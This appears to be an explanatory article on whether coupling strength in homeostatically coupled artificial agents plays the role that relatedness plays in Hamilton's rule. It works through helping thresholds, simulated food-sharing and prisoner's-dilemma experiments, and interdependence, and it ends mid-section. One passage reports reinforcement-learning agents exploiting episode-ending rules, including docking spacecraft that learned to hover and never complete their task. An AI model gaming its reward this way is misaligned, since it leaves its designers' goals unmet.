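# Coupling strength as an analogue of relatedness: when altruism between artificial agents is evolutionarily stable

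## What are homeostatic coupling and Hamilton's rule?

Homeostatic coupling is a way of designing artificial agents so that one agent's need counts as part of another's. Each agent regulates some internal quantity, such as its store of energy. The designer adds the partner's shortfall, multiplied by a weight, to the shortfall that the agent works to reduce. Such an agent may give food away while it is hungry.

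Hamilton's rule, from evolutionary biology, is about sixty years older. It gives the condition under which natural selection spreads a tendency to help others even though helping reduces the helper's own reproduction. It also contains a weight, the relatedness between helper and recipient. The two conditions have the same algebraic form, so coupling strength might play the role in artificial agents that relatedness plays in animals. How far the comparison holds depends on what each quantity measures.

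### Drive, reward and the coupled drive

Animals keep their body temperature, blood sugar and much else within narrow limits. Biologists call this homeostasis, and they call the preferred value of each quantity its set point. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) built a theory of learning on homeostasis in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They define the drive, D, as the distance between the internal state and the set point, and reward as a reduction of that distance. The value of food therefore depends on the animal's internal state, and a meal is worth more to an animal that starts further from its set point.

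Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, carry the definition over to artificial agents:

r = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward, Dₜ is the drive at one time step, Dₜ₊₁ is the drive at the next, and β is a positive constant that scales the reward. The reward is positive when the drive falls and negative when it rises.

In one of their simulated worlds, energy ranges from −1 to 1 with a set point of 0, the drive is the square of the energy level, a piece of food adds 0.1, and β is 100. An agent at −0.5 that eats moves to −0.4, if we ignore the little energy it burns at every step. Its drive falls from 0.25 to 0.16, so the reward is 100 × 0.09 = 9. For an agent at −0.2, the same food lowers the drive from 0.04 to 0.01, and the reward is 3.

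The agent is rewarded for improving its state, not for being in a good one. Keramati and Gutkin proved that if later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the behavior that collects the most reward also keeps deviations from the set point smallest over time. Without that discount, an agent could stray far from its set point and recover the whole loss by returning later. We can therefore describe such an agent simply as acting to lower its drive, without using the reward formula. From here on, r stands only for relatedness, as it does in biology.

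An agent with the drive described so far has no reason to feed anyone else. Yoshida and Man supply one by adding a term:

D = D_self + w × D_partner

The weight w is the coupling strength. At w = 0 the agent gives the partner's drive no weight. At w = 0.5, the value Yoshida and Man chose, a fall of two units in the partner's drive offsets a rise of one unit in the agent's own. At w = 1 the agent weights both drives equally.

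Yoshida and Man separate "cognitive empathy", in which an agent observes its partner's internal state, from "affective empathy", in which the partner's state enters the agent's own drive. Coupling corresponds to affective empathy. An agent with only cognitive empathy receives its partner's hunger as an input, but its reward doesn't depend on that hunger. A coupled agent can earn reward when its partner eats, even if it can't observe the partner's state.

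Suppose now that an agent at −0.2 holds one piece of food and its partner is at −0.5. If the agent eats, its own drive falls by 0.03. If it passes the food, the partner's drive falls by 0.09. The cost of helping, C, is the 0.03 that the agent forgoes, and the benefit, B, is the partner's 0.09, both in drive units. Passing lowers the coupled drive by more than eating does whenever 0.09w is greater than 0.03, that is, for any w above one third. The general condition is:

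wB > C

This is the one-step version. Agents in simulations have to learn what their actions do and weigh consequences many steps ahead, which affects how strong the coupling must be in practice.

### Hamilton's rule

When W. D. Hamilton took up the problem, mathematical models of natural selection had almost no room for a trait that lowers its bearer's own reproduction. Parental care was the familiar exception, and Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, started from it. A gene that makes a parent spend effort on its young can spread because each of the young has an even chance of carrying that gene. But a full brother or sister has an even chance of carrying it too. As far as the gene's spread is concerned, offspring are special only in being close relatives, and help to other relatives can pay in the same way at a suitable discount. In its now standard form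 the rule is:

rB > C

B and C measure reproductive success, which Hamilton counted in adult offspring. C is the average number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and B is the number the recipient gains. The relatedness r is the weight given to B when comparing it with C. *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* (2013) describes r as the genetic discount for substituting the recipient's reproduction for the helper's.

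For full siblings, r is 1/2. Suppose a bird's alarm call draws the predator's attention, so that on average the caller loses one offspring and its brother gains three. Half of the brother's gain is 1.5, which is more than the caller's loss of 1, so the tendency to call spreads. If the brother gains only 1.5 offspring, the discounted gain is 0.75 and the tendency dies out. Hamilton expressed the rule as a ratio of gain to loss that must exceed 1/r, which is two for a full sibling, four for a half-sibling and eight for a first cousin. He wrote that in the world of his model, an animal would give up its life only to save "more than two brothers", or the equivalent in more distant relatives.

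The bird does not need to know any of this. A biologist cannot measure B and C from a single life either, because they are effects on the expected number of offspring, and the actual number depends on many other events (Allen, 2025, *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*).

### What relatedness measures

r is often wrongly described as the share of genes two individuals have in common. The American anthropologist Sherwood Washburn saw in the 1970s that this definition leads to an absurd conclusion. All members of a species share more than 99 percent of their genes, so under this definition r would be close to 1 between any two people, and selection should have produced altruism toward everyone.

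The answer is that r measures similarity above the population average. Krupp and Maciejewski (2022), in *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice*, give the formula

r = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄)

where Q is the chance that helper and recipient carry identical copies of the gene behind the behavior, and Q̄ is the same chance for two random members of the population. The same subtraction deals with Washburn's figures. Say that two strangers match at 99 percent of their genes. Full siblings match for certain on the half that they inherited in common and at 99 percent on the rest, which comes to 99.5 percent. Siblings are then halfway between the average and complete identity, (99.5 − 99) / (100 − 99) = 1/2, and strangers score zero.

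Hamilton's algebra already contained the reason for subtracting the average. He split the effect of an act into a part that falls on copies of the helper's own genes and a part that falls on genes in the same proportions as in the population. He called the second part the diluting effect. It can slow selection but cannot change its direction, because a benefit spread over carriers and non-carriers in their existing proportions leaves those proportions unchanged.

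Suppose that 90 percent of a population carries a gene for helping. If individuals meet at random, carriers and non-carriers alike have a 90 percent chance of meeting a carrier. Carriers therefore receive no more help than non-carriers, but only carriers lose fitness by helping. In *Two-level Fisher-Wright framework with selection and migration* (2011), relatedness (r) is the chance that the partner carries the trait given that the actor does, minus the chance given that the actor does not. Under random meeting, r = 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. If r were 1/2, the two chances would be 0.95 and 0.45.

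This definition does not refer to ancestry. Kinship can make r positive, but so can anything else that brings carriers together more often than random matching would. Such non-random meeting is called assortment. *The inclusive fitness controversy* extends the rule to cases where r is positive for reasons other than kinship. Artificial agents have no relatives in the ordinary sense, so assortment is what matters for them.

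Relatedness also depends on which average it is measured against. Where individuals compete mainly with their neighbors, Krupp and Maciejewski measure it against those neighbors. If an animal's recipient and neighbors are all equally close kin, its relatedness to the recipient is then zero, and selection does not favor any sacrifice to help the recipient.

### Evolutionary stability

Richard Dawkins answered Washburn with a thought experiment in which a few individuals who help only their kin join a population of indiscriminate altruists, who help anybody. The indiscriminate altruists help both types alike, but the newcomers' help goes disproportionately to other newcomers. The newcomers therefore leave more descendants, and kin altruism replaces universal altruism, even though everyone in the original population was helping carriers of the same gene.

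Dawkins was applying a test that biologists use widely. A trait is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, selection cannot replace it with any rare alternative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, John Maynard Smith introduced the concept in 1972 and credited the idea to George Price. In a large population whose members meet at random in pairs, the common type must do better than a mutant when each is paired with the common type. If they do equally well, the common type must do better than the mutant when each is paired with a mutant.

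Helping fails this test when agents meet at random. Suppose each helper gives up C offspring so that its partner gains B. In a population of helpers, everyone nets B − C. A rare selfish variant that takes help and gives none nets B. If B = 3 and C = 1, the selfish variant nets 3 offspring while helpers net 2, so the selfish variant spreads.

Assortment reduces the selfish variant's advantage. If relatedness is r, a rare selfish variant is paired with a helper with probability only 1 − r, so its expected gain is (1 − r)B. Helpers still net almost exactly B − C. Helping is therefore stable when B − C > (1 − r)B, which simplifies to rB > C. With r = 1/2 and the same numbers, the selfish variant gets 1.5 and the helper 2. The same condition determines whether a few helpers can spread in a selfish population, since each meets another helper with probability r and nets rB − C, while everyone else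 gets zero. In this model, Hamilton's rule is the condition both for helping to get started and for it to last.

That result depends on B and C being fixed amounts that add up. Biologists still argue about how general the rule is. van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, reports agreement that the classical form works where effects on fitness are linear and independent, meaning that each further bit of help adds the same amount, whatever the other party does. For other conditions, he derives rules with extra terms. Resisting the selfish variant is also not enough to make a trait stable, because a stable trait must resist every rare alternative, including individuals who help a little less or help a narrower group.

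### The two inequalities side by side

A coupled agent helps when wB > C, while a tendency to help spreads through a population when rB > C. Hamilton came close to connecting these conditions in his companion paper, *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*. In a summary he called unrigorous, he wrote that evolution shapes behavior so that an individual "will seem to value his neighbours' fitness against his own" according to their relatedness. Read literally, that describes an agent whose w equals r.

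The animals in Hamilton's model need not actually weigh anything, whereas the weight in a coupled agent is a number that a programmer sets. The costs and benefits also differ. Hamilton's model assumes that the effect of an act does not depend on the recipient's condition at the time, but in drive units the effect depends almost entirely on that condition. If the hungry partner in the earlier example is at −0.3 instead of −0.5, the benefit of a piece of food drops from 0.09 to 0.05, and an agent with w = 0.5 eats the food instead of passing it.

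The two conditions can also disagree. A designer can set w = 0.5 in a population where r is zero. The agents will feed one another, but if well-fed agents leave more copies, a selfish variant will leave the most. Among siblings with no concern for each other, rB > C may hold for an act that none of them performs until a mutation makes some of them inclined to do it.

So it is an open question whether w and r are the same kind of quantity, and what value of w selection would favor if agents could inherit it. The answer may depend on whether food is scarce, whether groups are larger than a pair, and whether developers retrain each agent only on its own performance. Dawkins's kin altruists displaced the universal altruists without being selfish, because they were choosier about whom they helped. Agents coupled only to their own type may similarly invade a population of agents coupled to everyone.

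## How strong must coupling be before an agent helps?

Dividing the condition wB > C by B gives the helping threshold, which w must exceed before a coupled agent helps:

w = C / B

C and B are measured in drive units, and they are expected values where chance affects the outcome. The threshold depends on the situation as well as on the agent's design. It was one third in the earlier example, but if the two agents trade places, so that the hungrier one holds the food, C is 0.09, B is 0.03 and the threshold rises to 3.

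### The threshold in a food-sharing task

Yoshida and Man modeled their simplest task on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh with a partner that had none. An agent called the Possessor has food at every step and either eats it or passes it to the Partner, which can do nothing except receive. Each agent's energy is High or Low. An agent at High drops to Low with probability 0.1 at each step unless it gets food, and an agent at Low stays there until it gets some. The drive is the negative logarithm of how desirable a state is, and Yoshida and Man set the desirability of High at 0.95 and of Low at 0.05:

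D(High) = −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05

D(Low) = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00

Being hungry instead of fed therefore adds 2.94 to an agent's drive.

Yoshida and Man did not calculate a helping threshold for this task, but the thresholds below follow from the published settings.

Suppose a Possessor that looks one step ahead is fed and its Partner is hungry. If the Possessor eats the food, it is certain to be fed at the next step. If it passes the food, it has a one in ten chance of being hungry, so C is 0.1 × 2.94, or 0.29. The Partner goes from hungry to fed, so B is 2.94. The threshold for w is 0.29/2.94, or 0.1. If both are hungry, the food is worth 2.94 to either of them, so the Possessor passes it only if w is above 1.

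| Possessor | Partner | C | B | Helping threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fed | hungry | 0.29 | 2.94 | 0.1 |
| fed | fed | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1 |
| hungry | hungry | 2.94 | 2.94 | 1 |
| hungry | fed | 2.94 | 0.29 | 10 |

The logarithms cancel out because both agents move between the same two states, so the thresholds are the same for any values of D(High) and D(Low) that make hunger the worse state. The thresholds depend on how likely the food is to make a difference to each agent. At Yoshida and Man's w of 0.5, a Possessor that looks one step ahead passes food only when it is fed and the Partner is hungry.

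Passing is more attractive to a Possessor that looks further ahead. A Partner that has just eaten stays at High for about ten steps, while a fed Possessor that passes risks only one hungry step, because it can eat on the next one. Yoshida and Man's learning algorithm discounted rewards by 1 percent per step. At that rate, compared with eating every time, passing once spares the Partner the equivalent of 9.2 hungry steps and adds the equivalent of 0.1 for the Possessor. The threshold for a fed Possessor with a hungry Partner therefore falls from 0.1 to about 0.011. When both are hungry, a Possessor with foresight can eat now and pass at the next step, which is better than the reverse order for any w below 1.

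All of this assumes that the Possessor knows what state the Partner is in. Suppose it knows only that the Partner is hungry with probability q. Looking one step ahead, a fed Possessor then needs a w above

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9q)

Immediately after a pass, q is zero and the threshold is 1. With each step, q rises and the threshold falls. With w = 0.5, the Possessor would eat twice and then pass again, once q has reached 0.19 and the threshold has fallen to 0.37. A coupled agent that cannot see its partner's state should therefore still help, but on a schedule and sometimes when the partner does not need food.

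### What the coupled agents learned

Yoshida and Man trained the Possessor by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and comes to favor those that earn reward. They compared four conditions. In the first, the Possessor's drive depended only on its own energy. In the second, it could also observe the Partner's energy. The third coupled the two agents by adding half the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own, but the Possessor could not observe the Partner. The fourth combined coupling with observation.

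Without coupling, the Possessor rarely passed food, whether or not it could observe the Partner. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), the workshop version of the study, explains that passing food always leaves the Possessor at some risk of going hungry, while eating never does, so eating is best for its own drive whatever the Partner's state.

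Both kinds of coupled Possessor kept the pair alive for long periods. The one that could not observe the Partner passed food often, so the Partner was seldom hungry. The one that could observe the Partner was more selective, passing food more often when the Partner was at Low. This is roughly what the thresholds predict.

In a second task, the agents had a continuous energy level and the Possessor had to do some walking. The food lay at the right end of a row of five positions and the Partner sat at the left end. Yoshida and Man measured how many steps passed before either agent's energy left the permitted range. In one set of runs, the agents had to judge the Partner's energy from its outward expression:

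| Condition | Steps of joint survival (mean and 95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Observation only | 356 ± 29 |
| Coupling only | 2147 ± 558 |
| Coupling and observation | 2625 ± 499 |

A Partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts 333 steps, because it burns 0.003 of energy per step and the limit is −1. The observing agents did hardly better than that. The gap between the observing and coupled agents is far too large to be chance. The gap between the two coupled conditions is less certain, since their intervals overlap. Observation should still have some value here, because the drive rises when energy is above the set point as well as below it, and the coupled Possessor that could not observe the Partner's energy fed it at many different energy levels.

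The third task put both agents in an open field where each could find food, eat it or hand it over. Occasionally an accident immobilized one of them until the other brought food. An agent might have had a selfish reason to help, since a partner that recovered could later help in return. Coupled agents learned to fetch food for an immobilized partner, but uncoupled agents didn't, even though both agents in a pair ran on the same neural network.

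Yoshida and Man tested only w = 0, which was too weak to produce helping, and w = 0.5, which was enough. The threshold could lie anywhere between them. Their tasks also demanded little of the helper. In the row of five positions, fetching a piece of food, delivering it and walking back takes ten steps, while an agent needs a piece only about every 33 steps. One Possessor can feed both agents with time to spare, so helping may delay its own eating but doesn't make it miss a meal.

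### A planner that scores only its own state

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, varied the coupling strength and located the point at which behavior changes. Sanyal's agent does not learn. It has a controller with hand-set parameters, simulates the consequences of possible action sequences and carries out the one with the best score. The score depends only on the agent's own predicted internal variables:

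- valence, a stand-in for how good the state is (weight 2.0)
- arousal (weight −1.2)
- a variable for how strongly a signal persists in the controller (weight −0.8)
- "body-budget error", which measures the energy shortfall (weight −0.4)

Before scoring, the agent computes its shortfall as its own distance below the set point plus w times the partner's distance below it. Valence, arousal and body-budget error all depend on that sum.

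Sanyal contrasts this design with one that adds a bonus for the partner's welfare to the agent's objective. The two differ less mathematically than this description suggests. Body-budget error is the coupled shortfall, so the partner's need still enters the score with a negative weight. Sanyal's design does, however, send that need through the same internal variables as the agent's own hunger, along a single path that an experimenter can cut.

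In the simplest test, an agent with an energy of 0.55 and one piece of food decides once whether to eat it, pass it to a partner with an energy of 0.20, or do nothing. In Sanyal's exact solution, the agent eats at low coupling strengths and switches to passing at about 0.91. Eating leaves the agent at 0.79 and its partner at 0.19, while passing leaves them at 0.54 and 0.44. The food adds 0.25 to whichever of them eats it, so simply counting energy would put the threshold at 1, close to Sanyal's 0.91.

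The closeness of the two numbers is partly luck, as a breakdown of the score shows. The entries below give the score for passing minus the score for eating, so a positive number favors passing:

| Part of the score | w = 0 | w = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | −0.500 | −0.100 |
| Arousal | +0.150 | +0.208 |
| Signal persistence | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Body-budget error | −0.050 | −0.031 |
| Total | −0.400 | +0.077 |

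At a coupling of 0.95, valence and body-budget error still favor eating, but arousal favors giving the food away by enough to outweigh them. An agent that compared only coupled shortfalls would keep the food. The threshold of 0.91 therefore depends on the weights Sanyal gave to valence and arousal, and it was found for one controller in one starting state.

Sanyal also built a longer task, a corridor with food at one end, the partner at the other and a hazard between them. An uncoupled agent fetched the food, ate it and stayed idle while the partner's energy fell to 0.02. A coupled agent carried the food across and handed it over at the ninth step. This left the partner at 0.27 and lowered the agent's final energy from 0.745 to 0.605. Giving an uncoupled agent access to the partner's state made no difference in either task. In the corridor, helping began at a coupling strength of 0.25, the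 lowest value above zero that Sanyal tried, provided the agents used energy slowly. Sanyal attributes this value being lower than 0.91 to the layout of the task, the longer planning horizon and the rate at which the agents use energy.

To check that coupling caused the helping, Sanyal applied three "lesions" to the controller. After a sham lesion that left the coupling intact, the agent kept helping. It stopped helping in both tasks when the coupling was switched off, and also when the coupling channel received a wrong value for the partner's energy. Each result held in 64 reruns, but the tasks contain no randomness, so 64 reruns provide no more information than one.

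Setting w to zero removes the only route by which the partner's state can affect the score, as Sanyal acknowledges, so helping was bound to stop. The breakdown for the lesioned agent is identical to the one for w = 0. The wrong-signal lesion is more informative. It still adds an extra number to the agent's shortfall, yet helping stops, so the agent's behavior depends on the partner's actual state.

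### When the partner's death ends the episode

Reinforcement learning usually proceeds in episodes, after which the task restarts. Yoshida and Man's food-sharing episodes ended when either agent had been at Low for ten steps in a row, and episodes in their other tasks ended when either agent's energy went past a limit. A Possessor that let its Partner starve therefore ended its own episode. In Sanyal's tasks, the agent's episode continues after the partner dies. Sanyal chose this rule because an agent might otherwise feed its partner to prolong its own episode.

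Such incentives do occur, and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) traced them to the common practice of assigning zero reward to everything after an episode ends. If each step brings a positive reward, an agent gains by prolonging the episode and may move in loops instead of finishing its task. If each step brings a penalty, it gains by ending the episode early.

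In *SCoCaT*, Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026) trained simulated spacecraft to dock. They started from an existing method that treats every safety violation as a chance of losing all later reward. Because a strict speed limit applies close to the dock, a craft that moved in risked its future reward, while one that hovered outside kept collecting reward. A small satellite trained this way entered the docking corridor in 3.7 percent of episodes and never completed the maneuver.

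In Yoshida and Man's tasks, this incentive is probably weak for an uncoupled agent, because agents are rewarded for reducing their drive, not for each step they survive. A Possessor that always eats stays at High, where its drive no longer changes and each further step gives it zero reward, so it loses nothing when the episode ends. The experiment supports this, since the uncoupled Possessors faced the same ending rule as the coupled ones and did not learn to share.

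A coupled Possessor does lose something when the episode ends: the chance to earn a reward by feeding its hungry Partner. The ending rule may therefore have strengthened the effect of coupling. All four conditions used that rule, so they cannot separate its effect from that of coupling. Sanyal's agents helped without any such pressure, which makes coupling the better explanation. But those agents plan with a fixed horizon and don't learn, so nobody has yet shown that Yoshida and Man's agents would learn to share equally well if the episode continued after the Partner's death.

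### Thresholds when both sides act

The Partner in the simplest tasks is passive. When both agents make choices, how much an agent can expect to lose by helping also depends on what the other is likely to do. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each agent cooperates or defects. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

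The same calculation works for these payoffs as for the food, with points in place of drive units. If the partner will cooperate, an agent loses 2 points by cooperating and the partner gains 3, so the threshold is 2/3. If the partner will defect, the agent loses 1 point by cooperating and the partner gains 4, so the threshold is 1/4.

Albarracin and colleagues gave the partner's payoff a weight λ and the agent's own payoff the weight 1 − λ, so that w = λ/(1 − λ). When both agents had the same weight, the share of rounds with mutual cooperation rose as follows:

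| λ | w | Rounds with mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 20% |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 53% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 83% |
| 0.70 | 2.33 | 99% |

Cooperation passes 50% close to the calculated threshold of w = 2/3. Albarracin and colleagues derived a point of indifference at λ = 0.42, or w = 0.72, from a model of what these agents expect of each other. The change is gradual because the agents choose with some randomness, so an agent slightly below the threshold still cooperates fairly often. The figures come from agents that also learned to predict their partners. This learning helped a little near the threshold, but it did not produce cooperation at λ = 0, just as observing the Partner did not produce sharing.

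In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) measured the threshold for groups of seven learning agents. In their Commons Harvest world, apples grow back only if the agents leave some on the trees. In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a river. Each agent kept a share of its reward and divided the rest equally among the other six. The researchers first trained the agents to be selfish, then lowered the share each agent kept in steps until the group performed at its best.

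In Commons Harvest, agents cooperated when each kept a 0.29 share of its own reward, but not when each kept 0.33. In Clean Up, the share had to fall to 0.25. The threshold weight on each other agent's reward, relative to the agent's own, is therefore between 0.33 and 0.4 in Commons Harvest and between 0.4 and 0.5 in Clean Up. Agents that had trained alone, and so had never learned to compete for apples, reached cooperation at a somewhat lower weight, though more slowly. The ratio C/B describes which action is better given how everyone else behaves, and a group that has settled into selfish habits may need a larger weight to leave them.

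### Weights set by genetic similarity

In all these experiments, a researcher picked the weight directly. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, derived it from a simulated genotype, which brings coupling closer to Hamilton's rule. Each of their agents carries a string of genes, and the similarity h between two agents is the fraction of positions at which their strings match. An agent's reward is its own payoff plus h times the other agent's payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs c and gives the other agent b, cooperation pays when

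hb > c

This is the helping condition again, with h as the weight and payoffs in place of drives.

Rosseau and colleagues created one agent for each of the 64 possible strings of six genes with two variants each. The agents were Q-learners, simple programs that keep a running estimate of what each action earns. Each agent could tell its opponents apart but did not know their genes, and had to learn by trial and error how to treat each one. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them was above c/b and to defect against the rest. When the researchers removed the other agent's payoff from the reward, every agent defected.

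Rosseau and colleagues describe this as a match with Hamilton's rule. The form matches, but h is not relatedness, which measures similarity above the population average. In a population with one agent of every type, two random agents share half of their genes on average. If c is 1 and b is 2.5, the threshold is 0.4, so an agent cooperates with an opponent that shares three of its six genes. That opponent is no more similar to it than a random member of the population, so its relatedness is zero and selection would not favor the help. The agent helps because its reward function includes half of that opponent's payoff.

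In a second experiment, the agents could not tell opponents apart, so each had to treat them all alike. Rosseau and colleagues placed the agents in eight communities of eight. All members of a community had the same three genes, and links were more common within communities than between them. This arrangement imitates what biologists call limited dispersal, in which animals settle near their birthplace and so mostly meet relatives.

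An agent with a single strategy must base it on the average similarity of its neighbors. If links between communities are a tenth as likely as links within them, that average is about 0.75, and cooperation is worthwhile once b exceeds 1.3 times c. If all links are equally likely, the average is 0.49 and b must be about twice c. In the simulations, agents likewise cooperated more when communities were more separate and when b was larger relative to c. Some cooperation also appeared when agents were rewarded only for their own payoffs, so the weight on others' payoffs does not account for all the cooperation.

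In the limited-dispersal experiment, assortment acts only through learning. It changes which action earns an agent the most reward, but not which agents leave descendants, because none reproduce. The genotypes stay as Rosseau and colleagues assigned them. They plan to study populations that reproduce and mutate.

The other experiments have the same limit. They show that an agent helps when it puts enough weight on its partner's state or payoff, and that in these tasks knowing about the partner isn't enough without that weight. Sanyal allows that observation might be enough in a richer system. But the weight doesn't evolve in any of these experiments. An agent that gives away food and ends up with less energy keeps its coupling strength, and no selfish variant gets the chance to replace it.

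## Is coupling strength the same kind of quantity as relatedness?

Coupling strength (w) and relatedness (r) occupy the same place in the two inequalities, but w is a property of an agent, which a programmer can read from its code, while r is a property of a population. Inspecting a single agent can't reveal r, because r depends on who else is in the population and on who receives whose help. Biologists also use a third multiplier of B, interdependence, which is easy to confuse with both.

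### Interdependence

*Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence* (Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues, 2018) defines interdependence as the degree to which organisms influence each other's success in replicating their genes. It is positive when they do well or badly together, and negative when one gains at the other's expense, as with predators and prey. Soldiers in the same unit rely on one another for survival whether or not they are kin. Maasai herders create interdependence on purpose, through a partnership called osotua. Each partner must give the other livestock when they need it and expects no repayment, and this pooling of risk makes it more likely that both herds survive.

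The biologist Gilbert Roberts modeled interdependence in 2005 as a stake, s, that one individual has in another. Suppose that a helper pays C, the recipient gains B, and a part of that gain, sB, comes back to the helper. According to *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, a helper with a large enough stake comes out ahead:

sB > C

With s = 0.5, a helper that gives up one offspring so that its partner gains four gets two back, a net gain of one. The partner doesn't have to return the favor or even notice it. The stake can also be one-sided. *Cooperating to show that you care* describes a case where A's ordinary activity happens to benefit B. B then has an interest in keeping A alive, but A may have no such interest in B.

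| | Coupling strength (w) | Relatedness (r) | Interdependence (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How heavily an agent weighs its partner's drive | How much likelier than chance the recipient is to carry the helper's trait | How much of the partner's gain or loss comes back to the helper |
| Who or what sets it | A designer, or inheritance and learning | Who meets whom | Shared tasks, risks, offspring and rules |
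| Range | Any number | At most 1; can be negative | Any number |
| Can it differ between the two partners? | Yes | Usually not | Yes |

Ants, bees and wasps are an exception to the last entry for relatedness because their males have a mother but no father. A gene in a male therefore has a one in two chance of being in his sister, while a gene in the sister has only a one in four chance of being in him.

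Aktipis and colleagues count relatedness as one source of interdependence, since an organism's genes also reach the next generation through its kin. In the table, s covers only what comes back to the helper's own reproduction. With this narrower definition, r and s add, so if we ignore further rounds of feedback, selection favors helping when (r + s)B > C. A tendency to help can then spread even at r = 0, because helpers themselves benefit.

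Yoshida and Man's food-sharing task shows that a stake in another agent's survival doesn't lead an agent to help unless something inside it responds to that stake. The Possessor's run ended when the Partner starved, yet an uncoupled Possessor rarely passed food. In the version with walking, coupled agents lasted several times as long as uncoupled ones. If agents that lasted longer had left more copies, coupling would have increased the helper's own reproduction, even with no relatedness.

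### Why an agent helps and why helping persists

Biologists distinguish proximate explanations, which describe how a behavior works, from ultimate explanations, which describe why it exists (*Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*). The two complement each other, so neither can replace the other.

Coupling strength is part of the proximate explanation of altruism. A coupled Possessor passes food because the Partner's hunger raises the Possessor's own drive. Relatedness is part of the ultimate explanation, since it helps explain why agents with that design persist over many generations.

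Coupling strength and relatedness can differ, as in a population of a hundred neural networks that each control many agents. Fifty have w = 0.5 and help whenever they can, and the other fifty have w = 0 and never help. Each act of help leaves the helper with one fewer copy of itself in the next generation and the recipient with three more.

If the agents meet at random, r is zero. A coupled agent pays 1 and receives 3 half the time, so it nets 0.5 copies, while an uncoupled agent nets 1.5. The coupled agents have high w and keep helping, but they become rarer every generation. If each agent instead meets only agents that run on its own network, r is 1. Coupled agents then net 2 copies and uncoupled agents net none, so selection favors the coupled agents, even though only the pairing has changed and the agents' code is the same.

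The second arrangement also contains the opposite combination, low w and high r. An uncoupled agent that meets its own copy keeps its food, although a mutant network that shared would leave more copies. Yoshida and Man's open-field task came close to this case. Both agents in a pair ran on the same network, and without coupling they still left each other immobilized. (It was not quite the same case. With only one network in the population, no partner can be more similar than average, so r has no value.)

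For an artificial agent, the ultimate explanation may involve no selection. Yoshida and Man's Possessor had a w of 0.5 because they chose that number.

The usual language of evolutionary biology makes the distinction easy to miss. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, write that relatedness expresses "the value the actor places on" changes in the number of offspring. The phrase is shorthand for what selection favors, and it describes the organism as if it were trying to maximize something. It is close to literally true of a coupled agent, but the value that agent places on the other's outcomes is w.

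Economists who study the evolution of preferences distinguish three steps. Preferences determine what individuals do, their behavior determines their material payoffs, and those payoffs determine which preferences spread. *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2023) describes altruism as a positive weight on another's payoff, which is the same thing as coupling strength. Coupling strength enters at the first step, while assortment enters later because it affects who receives the payoffs.

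### Drive units and copies

Even where selection tunes w toward r, the two need not end up equal, because they multiply different benefits. A coupled agent compares drives, while selection compares survival and copies. Let k be the number of copies that one unit of drive is worth, with one value for the helper and another for the partner. An agent's choices then agree with Hamilton's rule only if

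w = r × k(partner) / k(helper)

The right coupling strength, w, equals relatedness, r, if relieving a unit of drive matters as much to the partner's reproduction as to the helper's. It is lower if relief matters less to the partner's. For example, *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* reports that termite-raiding *Megaponera* ants do not help an injured colony mate that is too old. An old ant may need help as badly as a young one, but it presumably has less working life left to save.

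The rate k can also change with an agent's condition, and then no fixed w is right. In Yoshida and Man's walking task, a piece of food lets whoever eats it walk about 33 more steps, and the run ends when energy falls to −1. Suppose that copies are proportional to steps survived, that no more food will come, and that w and r are both 0.5. As in the earlier example, the agent is at −0.2 and its partner is at −0.5, and the agent holds the last piece of food. In drive units, C is 0.03 and B is 0.09, so wB is greater than C and the agent passes the food. In steps, C and B are both 33, so rB is less than C and selection would favor keeping the food.

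The agent can also help too little. Suppose the agent is at −0.8, its partner is at −0.98, and more food will arrive in 20 steps. The partner will be dead in seven steps unless it eats, whereas the agent can easily wait. But eating would lower the agent's own drive by 0.15, and passing the food would lower the partner's by only 0.19. An agent that compares just these drives needs a w above 0.8 to pass the food, so at w = 0.5 it lets the partner die. The squared drive rises smoothly in the last few steps before death, with no jump at the end. A designer could make it much steeper near the limit, but would have to know how many copies are lost when an agent dies to get the steepness right.

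### When engineers choose the relatedness

Robot designers who apply Hamilton's rule soon encounter the units problem. Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, replace reproductive success with productivity, meaning progress toward a goal. In their introductory example, the cost of a maneuver is the progress a robot gives up, and the benefit is the change in its neighbor's rate of progress. The cost resembles a speed and the benefit an acceleration, a mismatch they call "somewhat problematic".

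They fix this by measuring C and B as effects on how progress changes. For each robot, they use a function that falls to zero as the robot reaches its goal. In the simulations, this function is half the squared distance to the goal. It is effectively a drive with the goal as its set point. This makes C and B comparable with each other, but not with survival or copies, which play no part in the design.

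Butler and Egerstedt then define the relatedness of robot i to robot j by the importance of their tasks:

r(i, j) = importance of j's task / importance of i's task

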